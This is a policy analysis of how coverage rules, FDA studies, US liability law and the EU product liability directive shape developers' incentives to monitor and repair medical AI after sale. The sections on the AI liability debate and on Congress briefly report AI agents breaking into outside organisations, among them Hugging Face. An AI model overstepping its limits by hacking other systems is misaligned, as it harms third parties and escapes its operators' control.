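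Zeitler and colleagues list no product that lost Medicare coverage altogether because its study results were bad. Few of the products may have been bad, but products seem more likely to go without coverage because no study is available than because a study had poor results. Four of the 27 decisions had no approved trial or registry at the time of the review, so patients could hardly get those treatments through Medicare, whether or not they worked.

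The approved studies have a mixed record. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) traced 116 of them up to July 2023.

| Status of study | Studies | With at least one research article |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32 | 21 |
| Active, no longer recruiting | 26 | 17 |
| Recruiting | 26 | 9 |
| Terminated | 14 | 4 |
| Unknown | 16 | 2 |
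| Suspended or not yet recruiting | 2 | 0 |
| All | 116 | 53 |

Four more studies had posted results only on the federal trials website, so about half had reported some results. Some of the others were still under way and may have reported since. The lack of an article is harder to excuse for the 11 studies that had been completed.

The studies that did publish produced 556 articles, many of which clinical guidelines cited. Cardiology accounts for 454 of them, and eight registries produced about half the total. Janda and colleagues caution that some of this research might have happened without CED. Zeitler and colleagues attribute the defibrillator registry's success to a few manufacturers having large sales at stake and researchers wanting the same questions answered. A sepsis predictor sold by one dominant firm might meet the first condition. A small developer with a tool in 20 hospitals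 would struggle to pay for a registry.

### Studies that FDA orders

FDA can impose a similar duty directly on the manufacturer. When it approves a high-risk device, it can order a post-approval study to answer questions that the original trials left open. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2015 that FDA had ordered 313 of these studies since 2007. Manufacturers had completed 20% of them, 72% were still under way, and 8% were inactive. More will eventually finish, because many were recent and most were making adequate progress.

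FDA can also order surveillance of a device already on sale. GAO counted 392 such orders between 2008 and early 2015, and 88% of them were inactive. In many of these cases, FDA had merged the study with another or the manufacturer had stopped selling the device. An order can be reason enough for a manufacturer to withdraw a product with small sales. This protects patients if the product is bad, but it also removes good products whose makers can't afford the study.

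FDA and CMS have different leverage. A manufacturer that delays a study for FDA can keep selling its device, because the agency is unlikely to take a useful device off the market over late data. Under CED, Medicare doesn't pay for patients the hospital doesn't report, so hospitals have a reason to report every case even without enforcement action.

FDA orders post-approval studies mainly for devices that go through its full approval process. Nearly all the AI-enabled devices on its list came through the 510(k) pathway instead, so few AI developers will receive such an order.

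### The 2026 change: RAPID

On 23 April 2026, CMS and FDA announced the Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device (RAPID) pathway, a faster route to national coverage. CMS (2026) said then that the pathway would take effect only on publication of a final notice. CMS published the details on 7 August in *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026) and took comments until October.

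RAPID is for devices with FDA's breakthrough status, and a manufacturer has to join before its main trial begins. FDA and CMS then agree on the outcomes the trial must measure, and the trial must include Medicare patients. If the trial succeeds, CMS publishes a proposed coverage decision on the day FDA authorises the device. CMS aims to issue the final decision about 60 days later for moderate-risk devices and 90 days later for high-risk ones. Until now, coverage has typically taken a year or more from authorisation.

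If the trial leaves gaps, CMS may still require coverage with evidence development (CED), which it considers more likely for high-risk devices. It would try to match the CED study to any study FDA ordered, so that one set of data could serve both agencies. According to the American College of Radiology's *Section-by-Section Summary of CMS Notice with Comment Period* (2026), coverage under CED would begin only after CMS had approved the study. A manufacturer without a study plan ready would therefore miss the fast start to coverage.

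CMS has paused intake of new candidates for Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies (TCET), an earlier pathway for breakthrough devices that dates from 2024. TCET used CED to cover a device for a limited time while its manufacturer filled agreed gaps in the evidence. Under RAPID, manufacturers gather more of that evidence before sale. This suits a product that stays the same, but a good trial result at launch is weak evidence of how an AI system that can drift will perform in its third year of use.

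Few AI systems are likely to qualify for RAPID. It covers only devices that hospitals or doctors can bill for separately, which rules out a sepsis predictor paid for from a hospital's general income. ACR thinks imaging AI could benefit, but notes that developers would have to show better patient outcomes as well as more accurate readings.

The new pathway could also prolong existing requirements to collect evidence. CMS proposes to put RAPID requests ahead of others when it can't handle them all, and ACR warns that requests to reconsider existing rulings may wait longer. CMS already has a backlog. A 2025 GAO report on the national coverage process reproduces part of the agency's waiting list and a letter telling one requester that its review had been postponed. Since CED ends only through a reconsideration, a longer wait would keep hospitals collecting data after the question has been answered.

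### Germany's deadline for health apps

Germany's Digital Healthcare Act of 2019 lets doctors prescribe health apps that the statutory insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, pay for. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps enter the official directory. An app must already carry the European safety mark for medical devices, whereas patients can use products in FDA's TEMPO pilot before authorisation.

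A developer with good evidence of benefit can apply for a permanent listing. A developer without that evidence can apply for a provisional listing by submitting early data and an evaluation plan from an independent institute. It then has 12 months to prove the benefit, which BfArM can extend by up to 12 more. If the developer doesn't prove the benefit in that time, BfArM removes the app. The developer sets the price for the first year, within limits, and then negotiates it with the insurers' national association.

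By the end of 2024, BfArM had admitted nearly 70 apps in little more than four years, most of them provisionally, and about ten, or roughly one in seven, had left the directory. Some lacked proof of benefit, and developers withdrew others. Medicare revoked two of its 27 coverage with evidence development (CED) rulings in 17 years, neither because of a failed study.

The deadline probably explains much of the difference. A German developer that collects no evidence loses its listing, whereas a US manufacturer under CED can keep selling to study hospitals for as long as the study runs. But a two-year limit leaves time only for short trials, which can't show whether a benefit lasts or whether the app gets worse.

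The Digital Act of 2024 ties part of the developer's payment to results after the trial ends. From 2026, at least 20% of the negotiated price must depend on results. The law also requires developers to report how often and how long patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. If insurers pay €200 for each of 5,000 prescriptions a year, the developer's annual revenue is €1m, of which €200,000 depends on results at the 20% minimum. A fault that reduced the results-based payment by a quarter would cost the developer €50,000.

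Unlike a payment under ACCESS, this money goes directly to the firm that can repair the software. Whether the money rewards repair depends on what the contract measures. Patients may use a depression app more often because they are not getting better, so a contract that paid for frequent use could reward the developer for a fault.

### Which version did the study test?

An artificial valve stays the same after a doctor implants it, and manufacturers release new models only every few years. A registry can record which model each patient received, so researchers can compare models, as in the stroke analysis. Software, however, can change several times during a single study. In its 17 conditions for CED studies, CMS asks sponsors to explain changes to the study protocol but does not mention changes to the product.

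Suppose a one-year study includes 100 patients with the disease that an AI tool is meant to detect, and the developer updates the tool every quarter, so each version is used on about 25 of them. If the first three versions detect 85% of cases and the fourth detects 75%, the study will report an overall rate of about 82%, which doesn't match any version. The fourth version misses about six patients and each earlier version misses about four, a difference small enough that chance alone often produces it. A study would need about 250 patients with the disease on each version to detect the drop reliably.

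The developer could freeze the software until the study ends. The data would then clearly describe one version, but hospitals would go without repairs, and if a fault were found during the study, the developer would have to choose between fixing the product and finishing the research. The shortest time CMS has taken to lift the evidence requirement while keeping coverage is four years, about as long as Epic took to replace its first sepsis model.

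RAPID raises the same difficulty before sale. A manufacturer that wants to change its trial protocol after CMS has approved it must get both agencies to agree. If the protocol specifies a software version, each update would need their agreement too.

Diagnostic software allows a cheaper solution that is not possible with heart valves. If the sponsor stores the scans of all 100 sick patients, the developer can run every new version on them, and reviewers can examine each case where two versions give different results. In the example, the fourth version would miss about 25 of the 100 instead of 15, and the comparison would no longer depend on which patients arrived in which quarter. The sponsor would have to keep the scans out of the developer's training data, or a new version might do well on them only because it had been trained on them.

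The study still needs new cases, because stored scans don't reflect a new scanner or a change in the patient population. They also don't show how doctors react to the new output. Testing on stored data works badly for software that adjusts treatment, because a different dose would have changed what happened to the patient next.

In its letter, SCAI asked CMS to keep CED for newly approved valves, so that each new model would have to earn unconditional coverage. Applying that rule to software with quarterly releases would keep a product under study permanently. CMS could instead match the evidence it asks for to the size of the change, for example by requiring a test on stored cases after retraining and new patient data after a change in intended use. It could build on predetermined change control plans, which already list expected updates and the tests for them.

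Germany comes closer to dealing with updates. Developers have to keep a record of changes to a listed app and notify BfArM of significant ones, and the agency then decides whether the app can stay listed. But the developer first judges whether a change is significant, and it may misjudge a small adjustment to an algorithm or have a commercial reason to call it minor.

### What happens when the study ends

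CED is meant to end once it has answered a question. When CMS has enough evidence, the product meets the ordinary standard for coverage and no longer needs the research exception that justified the study. This works better for a question such as whether a valve prolongs life than for a fault that may appear in any year. If an AI system has a 20% chance of developing a fault each year, as in the earlier worked example, it will develop two faults on average over ten years, and 1.4 of them will come after a three-year study has ended.

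Hospitals reported to the defibrillator registry for more than 12 years but never made it part of routine clinical work. When CMS dropped the reporting requirement in 2018, hospitals had a strong reason to stop, according to Zeitler and colleagues, because reporting took staff time and no longer affected payment.

The valve registry collected safety data for 14 years largely because CMS took so long to lift the coverage condition. Manufacturers object to that delay, but if CMS lifted such conditions promptly, hospitals would need another reason to keep reporting.

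At least once, before CED existed, CMS required hospitals to take part in a national registry, in its ruling on implanted heart pumps. SCAI now proposes a permanent registry for valves to measure quality, with CED reserved for unanswered questions. A similar registry for AI could collect less data than a research study, perhaps the software version, the output and a sample of confirmed diagnoses. It would cost less per patient than CED, but someone would have to pay for it every year.

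Even then, reporting is only part of post-deployment safety work. Hospitals send data to a registry because their payment depends on it, but CED does not require the developer to act on what the data show. The developer may repair a fault to protect its sales or to get the condition lifted. Once the condition is lifted, only the sales motive remains. Germany's results-based share is the only part of these schemes designed to keep a developer's income at risk for as long as the product is on the market.

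### Objections from manufacturers and patients' groups

Manufacturers and some patients' groups say that CED keeps useful treatments from people who need them. The Alliance for Aging Research's *Facade of Evidence* (2023) argues that CED is unlawful because Congress never explicitly authorised it, and criticises Medicare for refusing to pay for an FDA-approved product when a patient can't join a study. Patients who live far from a study hospital are most at risk of losing access.

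CMS replies that the statute allows it to pay for care within research, and that CED generally widens access because the products would otherwise fail the ordinary standard. CED does widen access if CMS would otherwise have refused coverage everywhere, but if CMS would have left the decision to its regional contractors, some of them might have paid without any condition. For TAVR in patients without symptoms, CED widened access, because Medicare previously paid only after symptoms appeared.

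Delays in coverage can be deadly. In a large US study that CMS cites, about 45% of people with untreated severe aortic stenosis died within four years, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait* (2026). FDA approved the Edwards valve for patients without symptoms in April 2025, and Medicare coverage followed about 16 months later. The wait came from the decision process rather than from data collection. CMS took about five months to open the review after Edwards requested it, and nine more to complete it. RAPID could shorten such delays for new devices without weakening the demand for evidence, but it would not have helped here because it excludes devices that a national ruling already covers.

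The complaint about cost is stronger for small hospitals. Loo and Shields argue in *Cost and resource burden of coverage with evidence development* that patients and providers carry the burden, and that CMS gives little indication of when it will end. If CMS required a registry for the coronary plaque software at the valve registry's price of $10,500 a year, the fee would take about 2% of a hospital's Medicare payments for the analyses if it analysed 500 scans a year, and 22% if it analysed 50. A fee per scan would spread the cost more evenly. Software can also record its own version and output automatically, so hospitals would need staff mainly to establish the correct diagnosis, which they could do for a sample of scans.

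Both sides of the valve dispute have money at stake. The two societies that run the registry argued for keeping it, and they receive fees from it, as Townhall complains. Edwards stood to gain from a larger market. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they are a reason to give results such as the stroke analysis more weight than either side's letters.

Some of the restrictions that critics blame on CED have little to do with collecting data. The valve ruling limited the procedure to hospitals and teams with enough experience, and required patients to see both a surgeon and a cardiologist. CMS could relax those rules to let more hospitals offer the treatment and still require each to report its patients' outcomes.

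## What liability law asks of developers after sale

A liability claim arises from an injury, so a developer can face one years after a coverage study has ended, without anyone having set a target beforehand. How strongly this pushes a developer to monitor and update a product depends on what an injured person has to prove. US courts mostly judge a product as it was on the day of sale, though developers also have a limited duty to warn afterwards. A stricter European Union rule for software, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, makes developers liable for defects that arise after sale for as long as they can still change the product.

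### The duty to warn in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, much of it made by judges. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises it in "Restatements" that courts may adopt or ignore. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) covers warnings after sale. A seller is liable for harm caused by its silence if, in the wording quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, "a reasonable person in the seller's position would provide such a warning". A reasonable seller would do so when four conditions hold:

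- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people who need the warning, and they probably don't know of the risk;
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on;
- the risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

The duty can apply to a product that was not defective when sold, according to In Compliance Magazine's *The Risk of Post-Sale Safety Improvements*. The duty could therefore cover an AI system that worked well at release and later drifted.

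Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, reports that the two law professors who drafted the Restatement called the duty to warn after sale "timeless" and a "monster duty". The duty is burdensome for a maker of washing machines, because it doesn't know who owns its machines ten years later. An AI developer usually has a list of its customers and a way to reach them, so it can seldom argue that a warning would have been impractical.

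It is less clear whether a developer must look for faults. Under the Restatement's commentary, constantly monitoring products after sale is usually too burdensome to require, although a seller with grounds for suspicion may have to investigate. Makers of prescription drugs and devices are an exception and have a continuing duty to test and monitor. A developer of medical AI may therefore have a legal reason to monitor its product even before complaints arrive, unlike the developer of a general AI system. According to the law firm Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, New Jersey's statute refers to dangers that a manufacturer "discovers or reasonably should discover" after sale, so a firm there can't defend itself by saying it never checked.

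Other states require less. Bexis, who writes from the manufacturers' side on the Drug and Device Law blog, cites a 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision that rejected a post-sale duty to warn, and federal rulings that found no such duty in Mississippi or Oklahoma. A developer with customers in every state will probably still warn them all, since an extra email costs almost nothing.

The duty under section 10 ends with the warning, so a developer that tells hospitals its sepsis predictor now misses more cases may have met it without repairing anything. The hospital must then either keep using the worse tool or go without it. In Spier's model, warned customers stop using a dangerous product because they would bear the harm themselves, but a warned hospital decides on behalf of patients who never see the warning.

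### Why courts rarely order recalls

Walter Adams fell from a personnel lift made by Genie Industries and sued. In *Adams v Genie Industries, Inc* (2010), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the jury's finding that Genie had designed the lift defectively. But it ruled that the trial judge should not have asked the jury whether Genie was also negligent in failing to retrofit or recall it. According to Abnormal Use's *New York High Court Affirms Plaintiff’s Verdict in Lift Case* (2010), the alleged negligence ran from 1986 to 1997, and the court treated the trial judge's mistake as harmless. Adams kept his award because the lift was defective when Genie sold it.

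In Adams v. Genie Industries, the court saw no reason to create a duty to recall because Adams had argued only that Genie should have recalled the lift for the same reasons it should not have sold it. That reasoning applies poorly to an AI system whose performance drifts, since the reason to repair it arises only after the sale. Most courts, however, have rejected recall duties in broader terms. Section 11 of the Restatement recognises liability only when a seller carries out a government-ordered recall unreasonably or not at all, or carelessly conducts a recall it started voluntarily.

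Courts that decline to impose a duty to recall products give two main reasons. First, finding, collecting and replacing mass-market goods can be enormously expensive, as a Georgia appeals court wrote in a case against Ford. Second, agencies are better able than juries to weigh that cost against the benefit to everyone who uses the product. The Restatement adds that if every improvement created a duty to recall, manufacturers would pay heavily for making their products safer.

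The Restatement's rule on voluntary recalls can discourage a firm from starting one, because a firm that does nothing faces no claim for a badly run recall. Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to adopt the rule for this reason, fearing that liability for a "good faith—but perhaps incomplete—effort" would lead companies to wait for a government order. By contrast, according to In Compliance Magazine, a California appeals court held a manufacturer negligent because it had neither told earlier customers that an optional safety device had become mandatory nor tried to fit the device to older machines.

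### The case for a duty to update

Some legal scholars think software weakens the case against recall duties. Bryant Walker Smith argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014) that courts may expect more of sellers after sale as sellers gain more information about their products in use and more control over them. If a developer knows about a fault and can remove it cheaply from every copy, a warning seems a poor substitute for fixing it.

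The objection about constant improvement is stronger for software than for washing machines. If a developer releases a better version every quarter, each release would make the previous one look inadequate. An update can also introduce a new fault, and some changes to medical AI need FDA clearance. A court could limit the duty to faults that pose a serious risk and that the developer can remove without a new filing, but it would have to judge, years later, whether the developer should have known that the repair was safe.

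Such a duty could also lead developers to build products they can't update. If the ability to change software creates the obligation, a version that runs on the hospital's own computers without a connection to the developer would carry less legal risk but be harder to repair.

### Repairs as evidence

If a developer fixes a fault, the next person to sue over it will want to show the jury the fix. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using a safety measure taken after their injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Most states have a similar rule. These rules aim to keep firms from leaving a danger in place for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault.

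*In Compliance Magazine* lists gaps in the rule that keeps later repairs out of evidence. A claimant can use the repair if the manufacturer disputes that a safer design was feasible. The rule does not cover improvements by competitors, and some states do not apply it to strict liability claims. Courts also generally admit evidence of an improvement made after the sale but before the accident.

The effect of that last gap depends on how the developer delivers its software. If the developer runs the system on its own servers, a repair reaches everyone at once, so anyone hurt by the old fault was hurt before the repair, and the rule protects the developer fully. If hospitals install updates themselves, some injuries happen after the repair is released. A patient harmed in 2025 by the first version of Epic's sepsis model could point to the second version, released in 2022. Such a developer can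 reduce its exposure by persuading customers to upgrade, but gains little from a release that nobody installs.

The rule is also limited to the measures a firm takes, and many federal courts have admitted evidence of the investigation that preceded them. An internal monitoring report that concludes a model misses a fifth more cancers on images from a new scanner may therefore reach the jury even when evidence of the retrained model is excluded. An article in In Compliance Magazine advises clients to assume that claimants will at least obtain the details of any post-sale improvement.

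The same author advises manufacturers to charge earlier customers at least the cost of a true improvement, because a claimant might present a free one as proof that the firm was repairing a defect. But charging customers to repair a defect also looks bad. Software firms include updates in subscriptions so routinely that a free one proves little.

### When FDA approval blocks the claim

A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to FDA's. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Supreme Court held that FDA's full approval of the catheter blocked the patient's state-law claims, because a jury that found the design unsafe would be imposing its own requirement. The Court noted that FDA spent about 1,200 hours on each full review, compared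 with 20 on a 510(k) filing.

Federal law mostly does not shield 510(k) devices from state claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court reasoned that finding a device equivalent to an older product sets no federal safety standard that a state claim could contradict. Nearly all the AI devices on FDA's list came through the 510(k) pathway, so their developers can face the full range of state claims. Developers of software that the law does not class as a device can face them too.

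For the few AI systems with full approval, the shield also limits claims about what the developer does after sale. The developer needs FDA's permission for changes that affect safety, so a patient who claims it should have altered the algorithm on its own would be demanding something federal law forbids. Patients can still sue over state duties that match federal ones. Some federal appeals courts have accepted claims that a manufacturer failed to report injuries to FDA as federal rules require, while others have rejected them. Where courts accept such claims, the developer faces more legal risk from hiding a fault than from leaving the design unchanged.

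### Clinicians, hospitals and developers

If a sepsis predictor misses a patient who then dies, the family can sue three parties, each under different rules. In a negligence suit against the clinician, the court will ask what a reasonable colleague would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded in a 2019 *JAMA* article that doctors face the least legal risk when they follow the usual standard of care, whatever the AI recommends. This encourages doctors to use AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. A doctor who overrides a wrong recommendation also has no legal reason to report it.

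A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and in many states it must also use reasonable care in choosing and maintaining equipment. A family could argue that a hospital was careless if it kept using a version of an AI tool with known weaknesses, or never checked whether the tool's alert threshold suited its patients. Nobody has settled how much checking is enough, and a hospital that audits its AI tools helps set a standard that courts may later apply to it.

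Patients and their families face several obstacles in suing a developer. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, which decides whether strict liability can apply, though a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a chatbot go ahead in 2025. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a maker of prescription products generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. Plaintiffs must also prove that the failure caused the harm, for example that a patient would have lived if an alert had sounded. The more a tool acts without a clinician, as dose-adjusting software does, the less room the developer has to blame one.

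Contracts also shift the cost of claims between developers and hospitals. Suppliers of hospital record systems have long used "hold harmless" clauses, which oblige the hospital to cover claims even when the software was at fault, and licences often cap what the supplier owes. Patients are not bound by these contracts and can still sue the developer, but the contract determines whether the developer or the hospital ultimately pays.

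If courts made the developer in the earlier worked example pay 60% of the harm, it would gain $0.42m a year from monitoring, slightly more than the $0.4m cost. Now suppose the contract caps the developer's payments at $0.5m a year and the hospital covers the rest of that 60% share. An unnoticed fault does $5m of harm and costs the developer $0.5m. If the developer finds and fixes the fault, the harm falls to $1m and its 60% share to $0.6m, so it still pays $0.5m. The fix saves it nothing, just as if it had too few assets to pay. The hospital would save $2.4m, because its payment would fall from $2.5m to $0.1m, but it can't make the fix.

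### What the European directive covers

Strict liability for defective products has applied across the EU since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by listing software among products in Article 4(1). Its preamble includes software that customers use through the cloud or by subscription, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

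A firm that puts its own name on someone else's AI system counts as a manufacturer too. If a company builds another firm's model into its product, an injured person can claim against both companies. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive unless someone supplies it commercially, but a firm that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. An importer or authorised representative in the EU is liable alongside a foreign developer.

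The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for work, and loss of private data. It excludes pure financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a firm selling such an agent under its own brand would be strictly liable if the agent injured someone, but would owe nothing for lost savings.

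Four provisions bear on work after sale.

Under Article 4(5), a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", whether or not it supplies any. Almost every AI system that a developer hosts meets this test for as long as the system runs.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider any ability to learn or acquire features after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Under Article 7(2)(i), a product meant to prevent damage can be defective because it fails to do so. A sepsis predictor resembles the preamble's example, a smoke alarm.

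**Later defects.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect was caused by any of the following within the manufacturer's control: a connected digital service, the software itself, a faulty update, a substantial modification, or a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety".

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Under the preamble, this defence covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and it depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so not looking for defects does not help it establish the defence.

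The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, as its preamble states. A developer may choose not to supply them but is liable for the resulting harm. Under Article 7(3), the release of a better version does not by itself make the older one defective, which protects developers that keep improving their products.

### A developer that stops updating

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer starts selling German clinics a tool that flags possible skin cancers in photographs. The tool runs on the developer's servers. In 2029 the developer stops retraining it but leaves it available to clinics that still pay. In 2031 many clinics buy new cameras, the tool begins to miss melanomas, and a patient is diagnosed too late.

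The patient has to show that the tool was defective and that the missed melanoma made the illness worse. A court would not expect the tool to catch every cancer, so the patient would have to compare its performance with its earlier performance or with what the developer advertised. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose its records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the case is too complex for the patient to prove, Article 10(4) requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

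The developer would reply that the tool was safe in 2027 and that the cameras changed. But the tool stayed within the developer's control because the developer could have updated it, and courts must also consider how other products will foreseeably affect a product. The developer's best argument would be that the wording of the clause on missing updates does not cover ordinary drift, since the preamble discusses that clause mainly in connection with cybersecurity. The patient could answer that Article 11(2) also covers defects due to the software itself. No court has yet ruled on the point.

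The result would differ if the clinics ran the software on their own computers and had ignored an update. The preamble exempts a manufacturer when the product's owner fails to install an update the manufacturer supplied, so the patient would have to sue the clinic for negligence under German law. The developer's position would also improve if it had handed the code to the clinics in 2029 and given up any means of updating it, because any later defect would have arisen outside its control. The directive therefore gives a developer some reason to give up the ability to update an ageing product.

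Claims under the directive expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, unless the injured person has already sued. For this tool, most claims would expire in January 2037. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Under the directive's fallback definition, a modification is substantial only if it creates a hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or raises the risk, so an ordinary repair does not start a new period.

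The developer's choice depends on the money at stake. The figures here are the same as in the earlier example, with the added assumption that the tool earns $0.3m a year before safety costs.

| Choice in 2029 | Yearly result if the developer pays 10% of the harm | Yearly result if it pays all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool running without monitoring | Gain of $0.2m | Loss of $0.7m |
| Keep monitoring and repairing it | Loss of $0.18m | Loss of $0.36m |
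| Withdraw it | $0 | $0 |

Selling the tool without monitoring it becomes unprofitable once the developer expects to bear more than 30% of the harm. The developer then withdraws the tool, because $0.3m of revenue is too little to make monitoring profitable in either case. Under full liability, a tool that earned more than $0.66m a year would stay on sale and be monitored. If few patients learn that software missed their cancer, the developer's position will be closer to the first column than the second, whatever the directive provides.

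Article 15 forbids any contract clause that limits liability towards the injured person. Businesses can still divide the cost among themselves. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to recover the money from a small software maker whose component it uses.

### National laws and the deadline

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December. A correction moved that cutoff by a day, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The 1985 rules still govern older products, so an AI system sold in November 2026 falls under the old law unless a later update substantially modifies it.

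By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the EU's new product liability directive into national law by August 2026. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) on the technology site ifun.de. The law is the first full revision of German product liability since 1989 and expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

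People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has passed it into law. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. This may let them treat software as a product, but probably not create a new presumption. A developer may therefore face stricter rules in Germany than in Austria for a time.

Some national differences will last. In Finland, manufacturers are liable even if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, so developers there pay even for faults that no monitoring would have found. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to obtain the presumptions. The law firm Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows countries to vary the threshold for obtaining them, and courts may have to decide.

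### The withdrawn directive on AI liability

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people suing for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault caused what the AI did. It could have helped people sue deployers as well as developers, and sue over harms such as discrimination that the product directive doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

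The dispute reopened in autumn 2026 after AI agents broke into outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a parliamentary debate on 22 October in which Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on loosening the EU's AI Act, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook.

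The AI Act lets regulators question and fine developers, but it does not compensate people whom developers harm. The product directive compensates only individuals, and only for products that have reached the market or gone into service. It would therefore not compensate Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, wants a liability act that also covers harm done during testing and development.

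Support for new rules extends beyond the left. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), published in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, names the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology work, maintains that the AI Act is enough to handle autonomous agents. The Commission has not proposed a replacement.

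### Proposals in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed bills with opposing aims. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive or limit developers' liability, such as the cap in the hospital example.

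The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish how their models work and where they fail, and update that information within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a new kind of failure. A developer that kept quiet about a fault could lose its protection, but one that documented the fault without repairing it could remain protected. Patients would then depend on doctors to read the documents.

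The agent break-ins have prompted calls for broader liability. A bipartisan group of senators has pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue this liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, so state law still decides nearly every claim.

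### When monitoring helps the claimant

Liability makes faults costly, which gives developers a reason to look for them. But looking also produces logs, test results and emails that claimants can use to show what the developer knew. In the United States, a developer that finds a serious danger and does nothing may owe punitive damages on top of compensation, so it can end up worse off than if it had never looked.

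In the worked example, let *a* be the share of the harm that injured people recover if the developer did not monitor, and *b* the share they recover if it did. The developer's gain from monitoring, in millions of dollars a year, is 0.2 × (5*a* − *b* − 0.3). If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.9, the gain is $0.46m, which still exceeds the $0.4m cost. Raising *a* by 0.1 adds $0.1m to the gain, while lowering *b* by 0.1 adds only $0.02m. Helping people recover for harm from an unmonitored product therefore encourages monitoring five times as much as shielding the records of firms that monitor, if each changes the share recovered by the same amount.

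Several rules raise *a*. Where liability depends on what a seller should have known, as under section 10 and New Jersey's statute, the claimant can win without an email showing that the seller knew of the danger, although someone still has to reconstruct what monitoring would have found. The EU's presumptions go further, because they apply when the technology is too complex for the claimant to explain. Under the directive's preamble, a court should also presume a defect if the product lacks legally required logging, so a developer can't gain by keeping no records.

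Other rules lower *b*, including the US rule on later repairs and the EU provision that an update does not by itself prove a defect. A 2005 US law keeps confidential much of the safety analysis that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but it was written for health care providers and gives developers little protection for their own files. In the EU, courts may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. But Reed Smith warns that in many member states claimants may obtain a company's correspondence with its in-house lawyers.

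The developer gains less from monitoring a product that has already been in use for years. Suppose that a fault, if there is one, has done $10m of harm by the time monitoring begins, and that finding it would raise what those earlier victims recover from 70% to 90%. The expected extra cost is $0.4m a year, which cuts the developer's gain from monitoring from $0.46m to $0.06m. Lowering *b* by a tenth is now worth $0.22m to the developer and raising *a* by a tenth is worth $0.3m, so protection for records matters almost as much as help for claimants. The developer therefore does better to start monitoring at release, before there are past victims whose claims the records could help.

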